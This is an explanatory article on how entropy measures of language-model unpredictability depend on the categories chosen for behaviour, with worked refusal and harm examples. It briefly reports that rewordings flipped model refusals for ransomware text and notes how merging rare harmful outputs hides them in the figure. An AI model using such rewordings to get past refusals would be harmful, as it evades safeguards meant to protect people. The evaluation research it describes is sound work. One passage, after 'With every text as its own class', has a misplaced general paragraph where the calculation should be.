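# How entropy measures of AI unpredictability depend on the categories used for behaviour

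## What does entropy measure when the outcome is something an AI system does?

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain someone is about which of several outcomes will occur, given the probability of each. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The mathematician Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 for telegraph and telephone systems. Researchers now apply the same formula to AI systems, especially language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can give different responses to the same request. The formula needs a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a language model does not come with one. Someone has to decide, for example, whether two refusals in different words are one outcome or two. The entropy depends on that decision, though readers tend to take it as a measure of how unpredictable the model itself is.

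### How a language model produces a distribution over responses

A language model writes a response one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, illustrate one step with a toy vocabulary of four tokens, each standing for an action a customer-support system might take next: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. The model computes a score for each token from the text so far. In this example, the scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, which gives 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The program then draws one token at random with those probabilities, appends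 it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

Two common settings change the probabilities before the draw. Temperature is a number that divides every score before the softmax step. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the order lookup rises to 0.869, and at 2 it falls to 0.453. A temperature of 0 usually means that the program makes no draw and always takes the highest-scoring token. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to total at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1.

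The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. If the first token has probability 1/2 and the second then has probability 1/4, the pair has probability 1/8. The model and its settings therefore fix a probability for every possible text, but there are too many texts to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of only 20 tokens. In practice, researchers run the same request many times and tally the responses.

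### Entropy needs a list of outcomes

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, began with a set of possible events whose probabilities are known. For probabilities p1 to pn, the entropy in bits is

H = p1 log2(1/p1) + p2 log2(1/p2) + … + pn log2(1/pn).

The term log2(1/p) is the surprise of an outcome, which is 1 bit at probability 1/2, 2 bits at 1/4, and 3 bits at 1/8. Entropy is the average surprise. For n outcomes, its maximum is log2 n, when all are equally likely. The four support tokens have an entropy of 1.39 bits out of a possible 2. The same scores give 0.69 bits at temperature 0.5 and 1.78 bits at temperature 2, so any entropy figure for a model depends on the temperature setting.

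Shannon could take the list of outcomes for granted because a telegraph carries letters, and the engineer has to reproduce whichever letters the sender picked. He wrote that the meaning of the message is "irrelevant to the engineering problem". His description of a source, which produces successive symbols with probabilities that depend on the earlier ones, fits a language model closely, but an AI system's behaviour has no settled list of outcomes. An observer can describe one run of the support system as a string of tokens, a call to a software tool or a decision about a refund. Hydari and Iqbal keep these levels separate because two responses may differ in wording and be equivalent for the task, while two database queries that differ by a few characters can return different customers.

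An *outcome* is one of the things that can happen when someone runs the system, described at a chosen level of detail. A *partition* divides all possible behaviours into classes so that each behaviour falls in exactly one. The entropy over a partition is the entropy formula applied to the total probability of each class. One partition is *finer* than another if it only splits the other's classes, and the other is then *coarser*. In many pairs of partitions, neither is finer, because each separates behaviours that the other puts together.

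A published entropy figure can be hard to interpret when the categories behind it are unclear. In *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) had 18 models write essays on subjects such as countries, apples and mammals, and estimated the entropy of their text at 0.57 to 0.62 bits per word, compared with 0.72 for written American English and 1.26 for spoken. The unit implies that the outcomes are words. Yet Scharringhausen checks the sample size by counting combinations of about 45 letters, digits and other characters, and bits per character are a different quantity from bits per word. A few of the high-temperature estimates are also below zero, which is impossible for this kind of entropy. Even without these problems, the comparison would cover only word sequences and wouldn't show how much the essays varied in what they said about apples.

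### Where the spread comes from, and whose uncertainty it is

The random draw is the obvious source of spread, but the program makes it with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same weights (the numbers learned in training), input, settings, arithmetic and seed will produce the same response, token for token. The entropy is therefore zero over every partition for someone who has such a copy and knows the seed, but above zero for everyone else. The probabilities depend on what the observer knows, as Shannon's wording already implies when he says the probabilities are given, "but that is all we know concerning which event will occur".

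Hardware and serving software add variation even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. These counts put the sample's entropy over exact texts between 3.7 and 6.3 bits. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", a split with an entropy of 0.07 bits. Queens is part of New York City, so if the responses are categorised by city of birth, the entropy at that point was zero.

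The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A slight difference is enough to swap two tokens with nearly equal scores, after which the texts diverge. Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025), in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, attribute the varying order to the arbitrary sequence in which parallel hardware executes its operations. Thinking Machines disagree, arguing that the order of the additions changes with the number of users' requests a server processes together. When they swapped in routines that add in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 responses came out identical, which is strong evidence for their account, at least on that setup. It also means that the response was fixed given all the requests on the server, and varied only for a user who could not see them.

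Rounding error can noticeably change a model's results even at temperature 0. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a reasoning model at that setting under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy on a mathematics competition across the twelve was about 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. They warn that a reported variance may mix the model's own uncertainty with rounding error.

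Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, changed only the inference engine, the software that runs a trained model. The same 7-billion-parameter model solved 61.9% of a set of school mathematics problems on one engine and 78.5% on another, and its vulnerability to adversarial prompts differed by 8.9 points. On each engine, the mathematics score was the same for all twelve seeds. A developer who doesn't know which engine is in use could therefore be wrong about that score by 16.6 points, even though nothing in the system is random.

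Entropy computed from repeated runs of one prompt leaves out the variation caused by changes to the prompt, which can happen without the user's knowledge. *Dating the Model* (2026) traces some of the variance in test results to the current date, which providers insert into the system prompt, the hidden instructions placed ahead of the user's message. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), a study of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, small rewordings flipped refusals at rates above 20% for some kinds of text, such as ransomware notes, but no rewording got either model to produce executable malware.

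That leaves the developer's own ignorance of the system. *Conditional entropy* can separate it from the rest. This is the entropy that remains, on average, once the observer learns some other fact. It equals the average of the entropies for each possible value of that fact, weighted by how probable each value is. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) uses it to write total entropy as the sum of three parts: one from ignorance of the model's parameters, one from not knowing exactly what an ambiguous input means, and one that remains when both are known. The paper is about uncertainty in predictions, but the same arithmetic applies to a developer who is unsure which system is running and how a user will word a request.

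Suppose there are two equally likely versions of the system and two equally likely wordings of a request. Version A refuses the first wording every time and the second wording half the time. Version B refuses the first wording half the time and never refuses the second. The overall chance of a refusal is 1/2, so the entropy over refusing or not is 1 bit. If a developer learns which version is running, the chance of a refusal becomes 3/4 for A or 1/4 for B, and the entropy is 0.81 bits in both cases. If the developer also learns the wording, the entropy is 0 bits in the two cases where the outcome is certain and 1 bit in the other two, an average of 0.5 bits. Not knowing the version therefore accounts for 0.19 of the original bit, not knowing the wording accounts for 0.31, and the random draw accounts for the remaining 0.5.

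Testing the system can remove the first part of the uncertainty, and fixing the wording can remove the second. The third part remains for anyone who cannot see or control the draw, but knowing the seed removes that last half-bit too. This is an example of an argument by Sale and colleagues, cited by Vashurin and colleagues, that there is no absolute line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty because it moves with the information available.

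### One request, four figures

In this example, someone makes a borderline request by asking a chatbot how to open a locked car without the key. The developer knows the model, the settings, the serving software and the exact wording of the request, but not the random draw. The probabilities below express the developer's uncertainty. To keep the sums short, the example allows only eight possible response texts.

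| Text | Probability | Meaning | Refusal class | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1/4 | Declines | Refuse | No |
| s2 | 1/4 | Declines | Refuse | No |
| s3 | 1/8 | Declines and offers a safe alternative (a locksmith) | Refuse | No |
| s4 | 1/8 | Declines and offers a safe alternative (a locksmith) | Refuse | No |
| s5 | 1/16 | Answers partly, with warnings | Partial | No |
| s6 | 1/16 | Answers partly, with warnings | Partial | No |
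| s7 | 1/16 | Answers fully, but wrongly and harmlessly | Comply | No |
| s8 | 1/16 | Answers fully and harmfully | Comply | Yes |

With every text as its own class, the entropy is

When the outcome is something an AI system does, entropy measures the average uncertainty about which category its behaviour will fall into. Suppose a system's possible responses to a prompt are sorted into eight categories, two with probability 1/4, two with probability 1/8 and four with probability 1/16. Each category contributes its probability multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by that probability. The entropy is therefore 2 × (1/4 × 2) + 2 × (1/8 × 3) + 4 × (1/16 × 4) = 1 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.75 bits.

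A guesser who chose yes-or-no questions well would need two to identify s1 or s2, three for s3 or s4, and four for any of the rest. The average number of questions is also 2.75.

Grouping by meaning, which in practice takes a person or another model to judge what each text means, leaves five classes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16:

The entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 2 × (1/16 × 4) = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.5 = 1.875 bits.

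The refusal classes have probabilities 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8:

3/4 × 0.415 + 2 × (1/8 × 3) = 0.311 + 0.75 = **1.06 bits**.

Sorting by harm leaves 1/16 for harmful and 15/16 for everything else:

1/16 × 4 + 15/16 × 0.093 = 0.25 + 0.087 = **0.34 bits**.

The first figure measures the developer's uncertainty about the exact words the user will see, and the second measures uncertainty about what those words will mean. The third measures uncertainty about whether the model will refuse, help in part or comply, and the fourth measures uncertainty about whether the response will be harmful.

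All four entropies come from the same eight probabilities, so the differences between them don't mean the model is more random in one case than in another. The partition by meaning is coarser than the partition by text, and the refusal and harm partitions are both coarser than the partition by meaning. Each of those steps merges classes, which can never raise the entropy. Neither the refusal partition nor the harm partition can be made by merging classes of the other. Texts s7 and s8 both comply, but only s8 is harmful, while s1 and s5 are both harmless but fall in different refusal classes. Harm is a different distinction from refusal, and its entropy is lower (0.34 compared with 1.06) because this model happens to be more predictable on it.

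## How far can the figure move when outcomes are merged or split?

The locked-car example gave 2.75 bits over exact texts, 1.875 over meanings, 1.06 over refusal classes and 0.34 over harm. A rule in Shannon's definition of entropy gives the exact differences between the first three figures, where each partition is coarser than the one before. Later theorems give the lowest and highest entropy that any partition with a given number of classes can produce.

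### The chain rule

Shannon listed three properties that a measure of uncertainty should have and proved that only the entropy formula has all three, apart from the choice of unit. First, the measure should change smoothly with the probabilities. Second, for equally likely outcomes, it should grow with their number. The third property is the grouping condition: if a choice is split into two successive choices, the entropy of the original must equal the entropy of the first stage plus the second stage's entropy weighted by how often that stage happens.

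Shannon illustrates the condition with three outcomes of probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The same probabilities arise if someone tosses a fair coin, takes the first outcome on heads, and on tails chooses between the other two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The condition then requires that

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + 1/2 × H(2/3, 1/3).

Both sides come to 1.46 bits. The factor of 1/2 is there because the second choice happens only half the time.

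Sorting responses into classes also breaks one choice into two, first the class and then the text within it. Suppose a class has probability q and one of its texts has probability p. For someone who already knows the class, the text has probability p/q, so its surprise has two parts:

log2(1/p) = log2(1/q) + log2(q/p).

Averaging both sides over all the texts gives the chain rule:

H(fine) = H(coarse) + H(fine given coarse).

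The last term is the conditional entropy of the text given its class. In the locked-car example, the model declines with probability 1/2 and does so in one of two equally likely wordings, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. One bit also remains when it declines and offers an alternative (probability 1/4) and when it answers partly (1/8). The other two classes have one text each, so no uncertainty remains. The average, weighted by probability, is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875 bits. Adding the 1.875 bits of entropy between classes gives a total of 2.75 bits.

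The rule also applies at several levels. Of the 2.75 bits, 1.06 come from whether the model refuses, partly answers or complies, 0.81 from the meaning within that class, and 0.88 from the wording.

Sometimes all of the measured entropy comes from differences in wording. If a model names the capital of France with "It's Paris" half the time and "The capital of France is Paris" the other half, its entropy is 1 bit when the two sentences count as separate outcomes and zero when they are grouped by the fact they state. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, use these sentences to show how a model that is certain of a fact can look very uncertain. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) similarly splits a different measure, the average distance between pairs of sampled answers, into variation within a meaning and variation between meanings.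 The paper recommends grouping equivalent answers first and then measuring only the distances between groups.

### What merging and splitting do

A conditional entropy is an average of entropies, none of which can be negative, so by the chain rule the coarse figure can't exceed the fine one. The two are equal only if no class contains more than one text that the model might produce.

Merging two classes with probabilities a and b lowers the entropy by (a + b) times the entropy of the choice between them. That entropy is at most 1 bit, so the drop is at most a + b bits. Merging s7 with s8, which have probability 1/16 each, lowers the figure by 1/8 of a bit, while merging s1 with s2 lowers it by 1/2 of a bit. An analyst can therefore merge a few rare behaviours, including dangerous ones, and barely change the figure.

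Splitting classes can raise the entropy by any amount. If a log also records the millisecond within the second at which each response finished, and all 1,000 values are equally likely whatever the text, the entropy rises by log2 1,000, or about 10 bits. Even splitting one rare class can add any amount, given enough pieces. Dividing s8 alone into k equally likely variants adds 1/16 × log2 k bits, so 65,536 variants add 1 bit and 65,536² variants add 2 bits. Merging all outcomes into one class always gives an entropy of zero.

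Merging categories can never raise the entropy, and splitting them can never lower it. If a model has 0.1 bits of entropy over meanings, and the harm of a response depends only on its meaning, then the model has at most 0.1 bits over harm. But a model with 0.1 bits over harm could have any larger amount over meanings.

Neither limit applies when neither partition is finer than the other, as with refusal and harm in the locked-car example. An analyst can still record both labels at once, which gives four classes: harmless refusals (3/4), harmless partial answers (1/8), harmless compliance (1/16) and harmful compliance (1/16). Their joint entropy is 1.19 bits. Someone who knows the refusal class has 0.125 bits of uncertainty left about harm, and someone who knows the harm label has 0.85 bits left about refusal. Shannon proved that the joint entropy is at most the sum of the two separate entropies,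 here 1.40 bits, with equality only if the labels are independent.

Either of two such partitions can have the higher entropy, depending on the system. The locked-car model has higher entropy over refusal than over harm, but a model that always complies and gives harmful help half the time has 0 bits over refusal and 1 bit over harm.

### The range for a fixed number of classes

Fixing the number of classes prevents endless splitting, but the entropy can still vary widely. In *Bounds on the Entropy of a Function of a Random Variable*, Cicalese, Gargano and Vaccaro (2017) worked out how much it can vary across all the ways of sorting n outcomes of known probability into m non-empty classes.

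When n outcomes are merged into m classes, the minimum entropy can be calculated exactly. It comes from putting the n − m + 1 most likely outcomes into one class and leaving each of the others in a class of its own. In any partition into m classes, the m − k smallest classes each contain at least one outcome, so together they have at least the probability of the m − k least likely outcomes. The k largest classes can have at most the remaining probability, and the minimising partition reaches that limit for every k. Entropy falls as probability becomes more concentrated, so no other partition into m classes can have lower entropy.

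The theorem gives an upper limit on the maximum entropy with m classes, and the true maximum is never more than 0.086 bits below that limit. If every outcome has a probability below 1/m, the limit is log2 m, the entropy of m equally likely classes. Otherwise, the calculation keeps the most likely outcomes as separate classes and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes, as though a single outcome could be divided between classes.

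Cicalese and colleagues prove the guarantee with a procedure from Huffman coding, a method of data compression. The procedure merges the two least likely classes and repeats until m remain. Every other class is at least as large as each of the two being merged, so the new class is at most twice as large as any other. At the end, the largest merged class and all smaller classes are within a factor of two of each other. The entropy of classes this close in size is at most 0.086 bits below that of the same number of equal classes.

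Finding the exact maximum is much harder. With two classes, entropy is highest when their probabilities are as close to equal as possible. An analyst who could always find that division could also solve the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. This problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a fast method that works in all cases. For larger m, Cicalese and colleagues use a related problem, dividing 3m numbers into triples with equal sums. But the difficulty affects only the last 0.086 bits, so it doesn't stop an analyst who wants a high figure.

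An analyst can divide the eight locked-car texts into two classes in 127 ways. The lowest entropy, 0.34 bits, comes from separating one text of probability 1/16 from the other seven. "Harmful or not" does this by separating s8. The entropy is low because s8 is rare, and separating s8 would give the same figure if it were harmless. Separating s6, one of two wordings of the partial answer, also gives 0.34 bits, though few people would care about that distinction.

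The maximum for two classes is 1 bit, and 15 of the 127 partitions reach it. One of them separates a plain refusal (s1 or s2) from everything else, a distinction someone might want to draw. Another puts s1, s3, s5 and s6 in one class and s2, s4, s7 and s8 in the other, so each class mixes refusals with answers. The eight possible figures for two classes are 0.34, 0.54, 0.70, 0.81, 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 and 1 bit.

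With three classes, entropy ranges from 0.67 bits, when the class probabilities are 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16, to 1.58 bits, when they are 6/16, 5/16 and 5/16. The refusal partition has an entropy of 1.06 bits, well inside that range. Repeatedly merging the two least likely classes until three remain gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and an entropy of 1.5 bits. This is 0.085 bits below the ceiling of log2 3, very nearly the largest shortfall the theorem allows.

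In real samples of long responses, the figure can move even further. The 1,000 Feynman answers from Thinking Machines took 80 forms, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The other 79 forms accounted for 922 answers, so at least one of them appeared 11 times or fewer. Putting that form in one class and all the rest in another gives an entropy of at most 0.09 bits. Another two-class partition of the same answers gives at least 0.91 bits, and the ceiling for two classes is 1 bit because no form had a share above 1/2.

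The range narrows when one text dominates. If a model gives the same text 90% of the time, sorting its outputs into three classes gives at most 0.57 bits of entropy, reached when one class holds 90% of the outputs and the other two hold 5% each.

A high entropy doesn't make a partition more useful for a safety decision. Cicalese and colleagues point out that the entropy of a class label equals the information the label keeps about the original outcome. The harm label keeps 0.34 of the 2.75 bits, and the meaning label keeps 1.875. Someone compressing data wants to keep as much information as possible, but a developer worried about harm may not mind losing all the information about phrasing.

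### Two systems can swap places

These shifts differ from system to system, which makes it harder for developers to compare systems. Suppose a second system is equally likely to refuse or comply with the locked-car request, uses one fixed wording for each response, and gives harmful help when it complies. Its entropy is 1 bit whether outcomes are grouped by text, meaning, refusal or harm.

| Partition | First system | Second system | Less predictable |
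|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 2.75 | 1 | First |
| Meaning | 1.875 | 1 | First |
| Refusal class | 1.06 | 1 | First, narrowly |
| Harm | 0.34 | 1 | Second |

A developer who compared the systems by text would conclude that the second is far more predictable, but half its responses are harmful, against one in sixteen for the first. Normalised entropy divides each figure by the maximum for its number of classes. It would not change how the systems rank when responses are classed as harmful or harmless, because with two classes the maximum is 1 bit for both.

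Reversals like this are not always possible. If a system gives the same text every time, it has zero entropy over texts and over every coarser partition, so merging outcomes can never make it less predictable than another system. The second system here has 1 bit, the maximum for two classes, over every two-class partition that separates its two responses, so no other system can be less predictable over those partitions. Outside such cases, a ranking over texts doesn't determine the ranking over harm.

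### The split between randomness and ignorance

Partitions also affect how much of the uncertainty further testing could remove. Researchers often divide uncertainty about a system's output into an *aleatoric* part, from randomness, and an *epistemic* part, from not knowing which model is right. In the most widely used version, given in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), the aleatoric part is the entropy of the output under each hypothesis about the model, averaged over the hypotheses. The epistemic part is the rest of the total. It equals the mutual information between output and hypothesis, which is the average amount by which learning the hypothesis would reduce uncertainty about the output.

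Suppose a developer has two equally likely hypotheses about a system, that it always refuses a dangerous request or that it always complies, harmfully. Either way, it uses one of eight equally likely wordings. If each text counts as a separate outcome, there are 16 equally likely outcomes and 4 bits of entropy. Learning which hypothesis is true would leave eight wordings, or 3 bits, so three-quarters of the uncertainty is randomness and the rest is ignorance. If texts are grouped only by whether they are harmful, the entropy is 1 bit, and all of it is ignorance because learning which hypothesis is true would remove it.

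Merging outcomes can also increase the share of uncertainty that comes from randomness. Suppose one hypothesis is that the system uses British spelling and the other is that it uses American spelling. Under both, it refuses half the time and complies harmfully half the time, with one text for each. The four texts are equally likely, giving 1 bit of randomness and 1 bit of ignorance. If the texts are grouped only by whether they are harmful, the bit of randomness remains and the bit of ignorance disappears. Identifying the right hypothesis would then tell the developer nothing about harm, whereas in the previous example it would tell them everything about it.

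Merging outcomes can't increase either part when both are measured in entropy. It can't raise the entropy under any one hypothesis, so it can't raise the average. It also can't raise the mutual information, because a coarser record of an output is never better evidence about which hypothesis is true. But the two parts can shrink by very different proportions, so either part's share of the total can rise or fall.

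Anyone who calculates the split has to use the same partition throughout. Vashurin and colleagues assume that the set of possible outputs stays fixed when a user clarifies a request, because otherwise the uncertainties before and after could not be compared. When they group answers by meaning, they sort the pooled answers once and apply the same classes to every model and every clarification. In the refuse-or-comply example, subtracting the randomness over harm (zero) from the total over texts (4 bits) would give 4 bits of ignorance, but two equally likely hypotheses can account for at most 1 bit. Using the same partition for both quantities prevents this error, but the resulting split still depends on which partition was chosen.

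Some researchers divide variance instead of entropy. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) measures ignorance about each label as the variance of its probability across hypotheses, then adds up the results. *An Isotropic Approach* also adopts a label-wise measure, citing objections to mutual information such as its failure to reach its maximum under complete ignorance. In the refuse-or-comply example, the variance formulas give 0.875 for randomness and 0.0625 for ignorance over texts, but zero and 0.5 over harm. Merging makes the measured ignorance eight times larger, although the developer's knowledge hasn't changed. This happens because, when the probabilities of texts rise and fall together across hypotheses, the variance of their merged label is larger than the sum of their separate variances. In this example, the variance measure depends on the categories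 even more than mutual information does.

Other writers have questioned the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for different reasons. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes, much as Sale and colleagues do, that a die roll is random only relative to a coarse model that leaves out the microscopic details. That dependence comes from how the model describes causes, whereas the two examples above keep the hypotheses and evidence fixed and change only the description of the output. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* collects contradictory popular definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue that two terms are too few for all the quantities researchers care about, and propose defining uncertainty in terms of decisions. That approach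 at least requires an analyst to state what the prediction is for, which the entropy formula does not.

### Other formulas

Shannon's entropy is one of a family. The Rényi entropy of order α is

Hα = 1/(1 − α) × log2(p1^α + p2^α + … + pn^α).

Higher orders give more weight to the likely classes. At order 0, the entropy is the logarithm of the number of possible classes, and as the order α approaches 1, it approaches Shannon entropy. At order 2, the sum inside the logarithm is the chance that two independent runs fall in the same class. As α grows without limit, only the most likely class counts, and the result is the *min-entropy*, log2(1/p), where p is the probability of that class. Some evaluators skip the logarithm and report that class's share.

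| System and partition | Order 0 | Shannon | Order 2 | Min-entropy | Largest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system, texts | 3.00 | 2.75 | 2.54 | 2.00 | 25% |
| First system, meanings | 2.32 | 1.88 | 1.57 | 1.00 | 50% |
| First system, refusal classes | 1.58 | 1.06 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 75% |
| First system, harm | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 94% |
| Second system, texts or harm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

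Every measure depends on how outcomes are grouped. On all of them except order 0, the ranking of the two systems reverses when outcomes are grouped by harm instead of by exact text. At order 0, the systems tie on harm because both have two possible classes. The largest-class share is easy to interpret because it is how often the best single guess would be right. For the first system, that is 25% of the time for the exact text and 94% for the harm label.

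*Geometry of Rényi Entropy on the Majorization Lattice* (Yadav and Shkel, 2026) gives the general reason why merging outcomes never raises entropy. After any merging, the k largest classes together hold at least as much probability as the k largest did before, for every k. This relation is called majorization. Rényi entropies of every order never rise when probability becomes more concentrated in this sense, and neither do the Tsallis entropies, another family that includes Shannon's. The Tsallis entropy of order 2 is the probability that two runs fall in different classes. For the first system, it is 83% when outputs are classed by text and 12% when they are classed by harm.

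The possible range for m classes is also similar. *Tight Bounds on the Rényi Entropy via Majorization* (Sason, 2018) extends the theorem of Cicalese and colleagues to Rényi entropies of every positive order. The same partition gives the minimum at every order, so "harmful or not" always has the lowest entropy of any two-class partition of the eight texts. Finding the exact maximum remains NP-hard, but repeatedly merging the two least likely classes still comes close. This guarantee weakens as the order rises, with a shortfall that can be up to 0.17 bits at order 2 and approaches 1 bit at very high orders.

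No formula that uses only the class probabilities can measure unpredictability independently of how behaviour is divided into classes. A formula that did not depend on the classes would have to give the same value after any merging, including merging all of them into one. It would therefore give every system the same value as one that always does the same thing.

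## Can coarser categories make behaviour look less predictable?

Merging classes never raises entropy, but it can raise other measures of unpredictability. These include entropy divided by its maximum, the uncertainty of an observer who sees only the latest label, and a version of entropy that physicists use for coarse measurements. Merging can also reverse the effect of temperature, so that a temperature that makes a model's wording more predictable makes its behaviour less predictable.

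### Dividing by the maximum

Suppose a model gives one answer half the time and each of three others 1/6 of the time. The entropy is 1.79 bits, and dividing it by the four-class maximum of 2 bits gives a normalised entropy of 0.90. If an analyst merges the three rarer answers, two classes of probability 1/2 remain. The entropy and its maximum are then both 1 bit, so the normalised entropy rises to 1, the highest possible score. It rises because merging reduces the entropy by 44% but the maximum by 50%. The same happens whenever merging reduces the entropy by a smaller proportion than the maximum, which is the logarithm of the number of classes.

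Normalised entropy measures how evenly a model uses the available labels, not how hard its next label is to guess. In this example, the best guess is right half the time both before and after the merger. The score also depends on labels that the model never uses. An even split between two labels scores 1 if the analyst allows two labels and 0.39 if the analyst allows six.

That difference affects published comparisons. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, told five language models to play people with a given mood, occupation, personality or political stance. They labelled the responses, partly with another model as judge, and used normalised entropy to compare how consistently the models kept to each kind of role. Occupation had six possible labels and every other trait had two. Multiplying each score by its maximum gives the average entropy in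 bits. These are the figures for one of the models, Qwen-2.5 32B, when it was judging by the trait it had to play:

| Trait | Normalised entropy | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Occupation | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Personality | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Political stance | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Occupation is the second most consistent trait on the normalised scale and the least consistent in bits. The same is true for Llama-3.3 70B. Reusens and colleagues conclude that models express happiness and occupation more consistently than personality and politics, but for occupation this depends on the normalisation. Normalising is defensible because six labels leave more room to vary than two. But someone guessing the label would be more uncertain about occupation than about any other trait in the table.

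Dividing entropy by a number that doesn't depend on how many labels there are avoids the problem. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question and divided the entropy of the graded answers by the logarithm of the number of paraphrases. Merging grades can't increase the entropy and doesn't change the divisor, so the score can't rise. The drawback is that the maximum score depends on the number of paraphrases. With nine paraphrases and three possible grades, the score can't exceed 0.5.

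Another option is to convert entropy into an effective number of categories, as *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) does for ratings on a six-point scale. This number is 2 raised to the power of the entropy in bits, which is how many equally likely categories would have the same entropy. A measure of uncertainty should fall when categories merge, and in the example above the effective number falls from 3.46 to 2 when the three rarer answers merge.

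Comparisons with chance can mislead in the same way as normalised entropy. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put healthcare dilemmas to 19 model configurations, ten times per condition, and recorded how often each configuration gave its most common rating. The median ranged from 63% to 84% depending on the question, against chance rates of 20% on a five-point scale and 14% on a seven-point one. The paper attributes the lower figures on the seven-point scale partly to the larger number of options. Merging ratings can never lower the share of the most common one, but it can shrink the margin over chance. In the four-answer example, the most common answer has a 50% share, against a chance rate of 25%. After the merger both figures are 50%, so the model's behaviour looks no more predictable than chance.

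### Losing track of the state

Suppose an AI agent always reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and starts again. Anyone who sees the current step knows the next one, so the uncertainty is zero. Now suppose the log labels both reading and editing "working", and labels running the tests "testing". An observer who sees only the current label knows that "working" follows "testing", but after "working" the next label is equally likely to be either one. Since two-thirds of the steps are labelled "working", the average uncertainty rises to 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3 of a bit.

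This is consistent with the rule about merging, because the coarser log changes both what the observer has to predict and what the observer knows. Someone who saw the actual step could predict the next label perfectly. The whole 2/3 bit comes from knowing less about the current step, and remembering one earlier label removes it. After "working, working" comes "testing", and after "testing, working" comes "working".

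The original cycle is a Markov chain, a process in which earlier states don't help predict the next one once the current state is known. Merging states usually destroys that property, as Geiger and Temmel (2012) explain in *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability*. Merging cannot raise the *entropy rate*, the average uncertainty about the next step for an observer who remembers the whole past. An observer who remembers only the last label has at least that much uncertainty. For the cycle, the entropy rate is zero before and after merging, but the uncertainty given only the last label rises from zero to 2/3.

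Forgetting earlier labels can also add almost no uncertainty. Geiger and Temmel give a four-state chain with an entropy rate of 1.480 bits per step. Merging the states in pairs lowers the rate to 0.733 bits. Their transition probabilities imply an uncertainty of 0.738 bits for someone who sees only the latest label, which is just 0.005 bits more.

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell worked out when a Markov chain remains one after its states are merged, and named the property *lumpability*. In the form given by *Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models* (2026), any two states in the same class must have the same probability of moving into each class. The cycle fails this condition because the chance of moving to "testing" is 0 from a and 1 from b. If the agent instead moved to testing with probability 0.3 from either step, and otherwise went on reading or editing,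 an observer who saw the label "working" would have all the information useful for predicting the next label.

The probabilities have to match exactly, which rarely happens by chance, and a tiny change to one of them can break the match. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that an analyst can always achieve lumpability by adding classes. In the cycle, the analyst would give the first and second "working" steps separate labels, which restores the three original steps.

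An analyst can also check whether earlier labels help predict the next step once the current label is known. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) sorts the steps of agent runs into clusters, then fits one model that predicts the next cluster from the current one and another that also uses the cluster before it. It keeps the simpler model only if the extra step of history doesn't improve the fit enough to justify the added parameters. Without such a check, a high one-step entropy could mean that the agent behaves randomly or that the log omits information that would predict its behaviour. The one-step entropy is still the right measure for a monitor that keeps no history, while the entropy rate applies to a monitor that keeps all of it.

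### Lowering the temperature

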